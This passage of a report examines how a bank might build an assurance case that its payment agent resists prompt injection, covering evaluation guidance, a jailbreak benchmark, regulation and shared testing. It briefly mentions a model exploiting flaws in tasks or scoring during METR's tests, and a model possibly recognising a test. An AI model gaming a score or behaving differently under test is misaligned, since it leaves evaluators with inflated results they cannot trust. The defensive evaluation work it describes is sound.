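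The bank would be arguing that the two systems are alike and so will resist the same attacks, which the paper calls a comparative argument. This needs support from a causal argument about what stopped the attacks in the vendor's tests and whether the bank has the same protection.

A good case also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument may fail. New evidence may contradict the claim directly, as when an attack gets through. The existing evidence may be faulty, for example because the judge missed successful attacks. Or the evidence may be sound but fail to support the claim, for example because the vendor tested emails but the bank receives invoices. For each defeater, the bank should record whether it has resolved the problem, is still investigating, or has accepted the remaining doubt, and who decided.

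For the narrower claim that the bank accepted after its transfer test, the case might begin like this:

The claim is that an outsider who knows the safeguards but can't log in to the bank's systems causes an unauthorised payment in less than 2% of attempts, and can't take more than £5,000 in a day. It applies to an agent that runs a fixed model version in the bank's harness. The agent reads emails, invoices and supplier websites, and pays only verified suppliers, at the account on file, up to £1,000 at a time. The claim depends on three assumptions: staff verify supplier accounts by a route that an attacker can't control, the agent can't edit supplier records, and the host gives notice of changes.

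| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater | New evidence needed at the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model usually ignores planted instructions | Vendor's 300 clean attempts | The vendor never tested invoices, and the bank's harness may drop labels | Yes: attacks through every channel in the bank's harness |
| The filter removes many attacks before the model reads them | Filter vendor's test results | Invoices differ from the text in those tests | Yes: detection and false alarms on the bank's own documents |
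| Code blocks payments outside the limits | Supplier's check of the code | Another tool moves money without triggering the rule | Partly: reuse the check, but inspect every route to a payment |
| Attacks within the limits rarely succeed | 3 successes in 600 attempts | The model recognised the test, or the attacks were too similar | Yes: the vendor has no equivalent |
| Losses stay within £5,000 a day | Code for the daily limit, and the adaptive attack test | Two copies of the agent each have their own limit | Yes: test the limit with every copy running |
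| The system in use is the one tested | Version numbers, hashes and logs | The host changes a filter without notice | Yes, for as long as the agent runs |

Only the code check still largely applies to the new deployment. The vendor's 300 attempts can help the bank choose the vendor and plan its own tests, but the bank cannot rely on them alone for any step.

The table also helps show what to retest when something changes. If the bank lets the agent edit supplier records, an assumption becomes false and the steps about limits need new evidence, but the filter's test results may still be valid. If the host replaces the model, nearly everything that depends on the model's behaviour has to be tested again. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes software to keep such cases up to date and a shared registry where auditors could trace the changes.

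An assurance case can also make a weak argument look convincing. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and an official review later found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The bank should have somebody outside the project look for defeaters, and should be suspicious of a case that lists none.

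### What evaluators currently do

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI recommends choosing a test set-up that suits the claim. These are one company's recommendations, though OpenAI hopes they will influence national and international standards. The examples in the last column apply them to the bank.

| What the tester wants to show | Suitable set-up | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| What a system can do at its best | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget for that system | How many invoices an agent can process correctly |
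| Which system does better | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | Which of two models to buy |
| Whether safeguards resist attack | The strongest credible attack by the stated attacker, including any harness the attacker would build | Whether a fraudster who has practised on a copy can trigger a payment |

The bank's claim is of the last kind, so a ranking from a shared harness can't support it, however carefully somebody produced the ranking.

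OpenAI also wants reports to explain how testers looked for misleading results. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or scoring.

Some of the guidance reflects OpenAI's own interests. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its agent product. That is sensible if customers will use Codex, but the test provides little evidence for customers who won't, such as a bank with its own harness.

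The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is an example of the comparative kind. Maple and colleagues start with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories, and put them to eight models with published weights. They then disguise the same requests with known jailbreak methods and try again. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without the attack − share of safe answers with it

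The average share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the average rise was about 21 points, though three models are too few to support a general conclusion about size.

A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. In a hypothetical case, one model's unsafe answers rise from 1% to 9% and another's from 30% to 33%. The second model has the smaller gap but is much more dangerous. The researchers therefore recommend reading the gap alongside the ordinary safety score and a measure of capability.

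The benchmark sends each model a single text message and doesn't test longer conversations, agents or tools. The attacker is always the user, so the benchmark doesn't cover prompt injection through an invoice. The bank could use it to reject a model that is easy to jailbreak, but a good result wouldn't justify letting the model make payments.

### Which rules require an outside assessment?

Few governments require independent testing of security claims. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and it allows the AI Office to demand access and run its own tests. The voluntary Code, not the law, calls for independent evaluation before release. The Code exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" and excuses developers that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

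The UK has plans for AI assurance but no requirements. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, sets out plans to build a profession of AI assessors, with agreed skills, a code of ethics and guidance on what information assessors need. The government considered accrediting assurance companies but judged the field too immature. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs that can recommend laws but not make them, argued that more is needed. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including a lack of legal powers to gain access to models and a lack of independent verification of safety claims.

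In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied to large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

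AVERI, a non-profit that launched in January 2026, wants outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. It has proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a short audit to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The Trump administration has resisted state regulation more generally, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. AVERI's levels are still a proposal, so a buyer who sees "independently assessed" in a brochure has to ask who did the assessment and what it covered.

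### Standard tests or tests of each deployment

Standard tests make results comparable and spread the cost of testing. A bank that writes its own attacks can't compare its results with anyone else's. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models under the new set-up so that a higher score would mean a better model rather than a different test.

Without standards, even regulators have trouble comparing developers' tests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds this problem in tests for biological risks, which use different methods, baselines and report formats. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers also decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions.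 Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them.

The objection to standard tests is that they measure a standard deployment that perhaps nobody uses. GovAI also makes this criticism, finding that developers have concentrated on ordinary public release and paid less consistent attention to other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users fewer restrictions. The evidence is stronger for agents. In Bai and colleagues' tests, a result from one harness could have badly misled users of another. Developers may also train their models to pass a well-known test.

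For a decision about payments, the second side has the better argument. A comparable number doesn't help the bank much if it measures a different risk. But most companies can't afford a full test of every deployment, and if regulators required one, many would probably buy the cheapest test they could find.

Pooling the testing of shared components would solve part of the problem. Independent testers would run the shared tests in several standard harnesses, and each company would test only its own tools, documents and permissions. Suppose 50 companies would each pay £200,000 for a full test, or £10 million in total. If the shared tests cost £1 million and each company's local tests cost £40,000, the total would fall to £3 million, or £60,000 per company.

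This leaves the question of whether the core's results apply in the bank's harness. The bank can check by repeating a sample of the core's attacks, much as exam boards put some of the same questions in different papers to compare them. Clean results aren't much use for this, so both sides should run the sample with the safeguards off. Suppose 10% of the core's attacks succeed in the standard harness, measured over many thousands of attempts, and the bank tries a random 200 of them in its own:

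- If 22 succeed, the rate is 11%, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.6 to 4.6 points. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, the two harnesses are equivalent for these attacks.
- If 38 succeed, the rate is 19%. Chance almost never produces a gap that large, so the bank should stop relying on the core's figures and look for the cause.

A match doesn't prove that the two systems would behave alike with the safeguards on, and it gives the bank no evidence about attacks that the core left out. But the comparison can still show, with little effort, that another party's evidence doesn't apply to the bank's system.

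### The access and independence this requires

Maple and colleagues keep their attacks private, so the bank can't run them. The tester could run them on a copy of the bank's agent and return only the results. MLCommons' ordinary safety benchmark uses a different compromise, dividing its more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private official set. The bank could use a public set to check its harness and pay for the private set before making an important decision.

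Testers of the core need more access than an ordinary customer gets. Under the Code of Practice, which applies only to systemic risks, evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning where appropriate, the results of earlier tests and enough computing power. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. It also forbids retaliation against outside researchers who test a model after its release, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The bank should ask for similar terms for its local tests.

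The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. This standard is demanding because in most established schemes the company under examination pays the examiner. To address this, a certification body supervises Common Criteria laboratories, and professional regulators oversee auditors. AI testing has no equally settled body to oversee evaluators. The EU's AI Office has begun to discuss who should qualify, in a workshop summarised in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

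Until such a body exists, the customers could pay for the shared core themselves, through an industry group that chooses the testers and receives the full results at the same time as the developer. The developer would still have to provide access, but it couldn't choose a lenient tester or withhold a bad result. The local tests need some independence too, so the team that built the bank's agent shouldn't choose the attacks, judge the results and decide whether the agent goes live.
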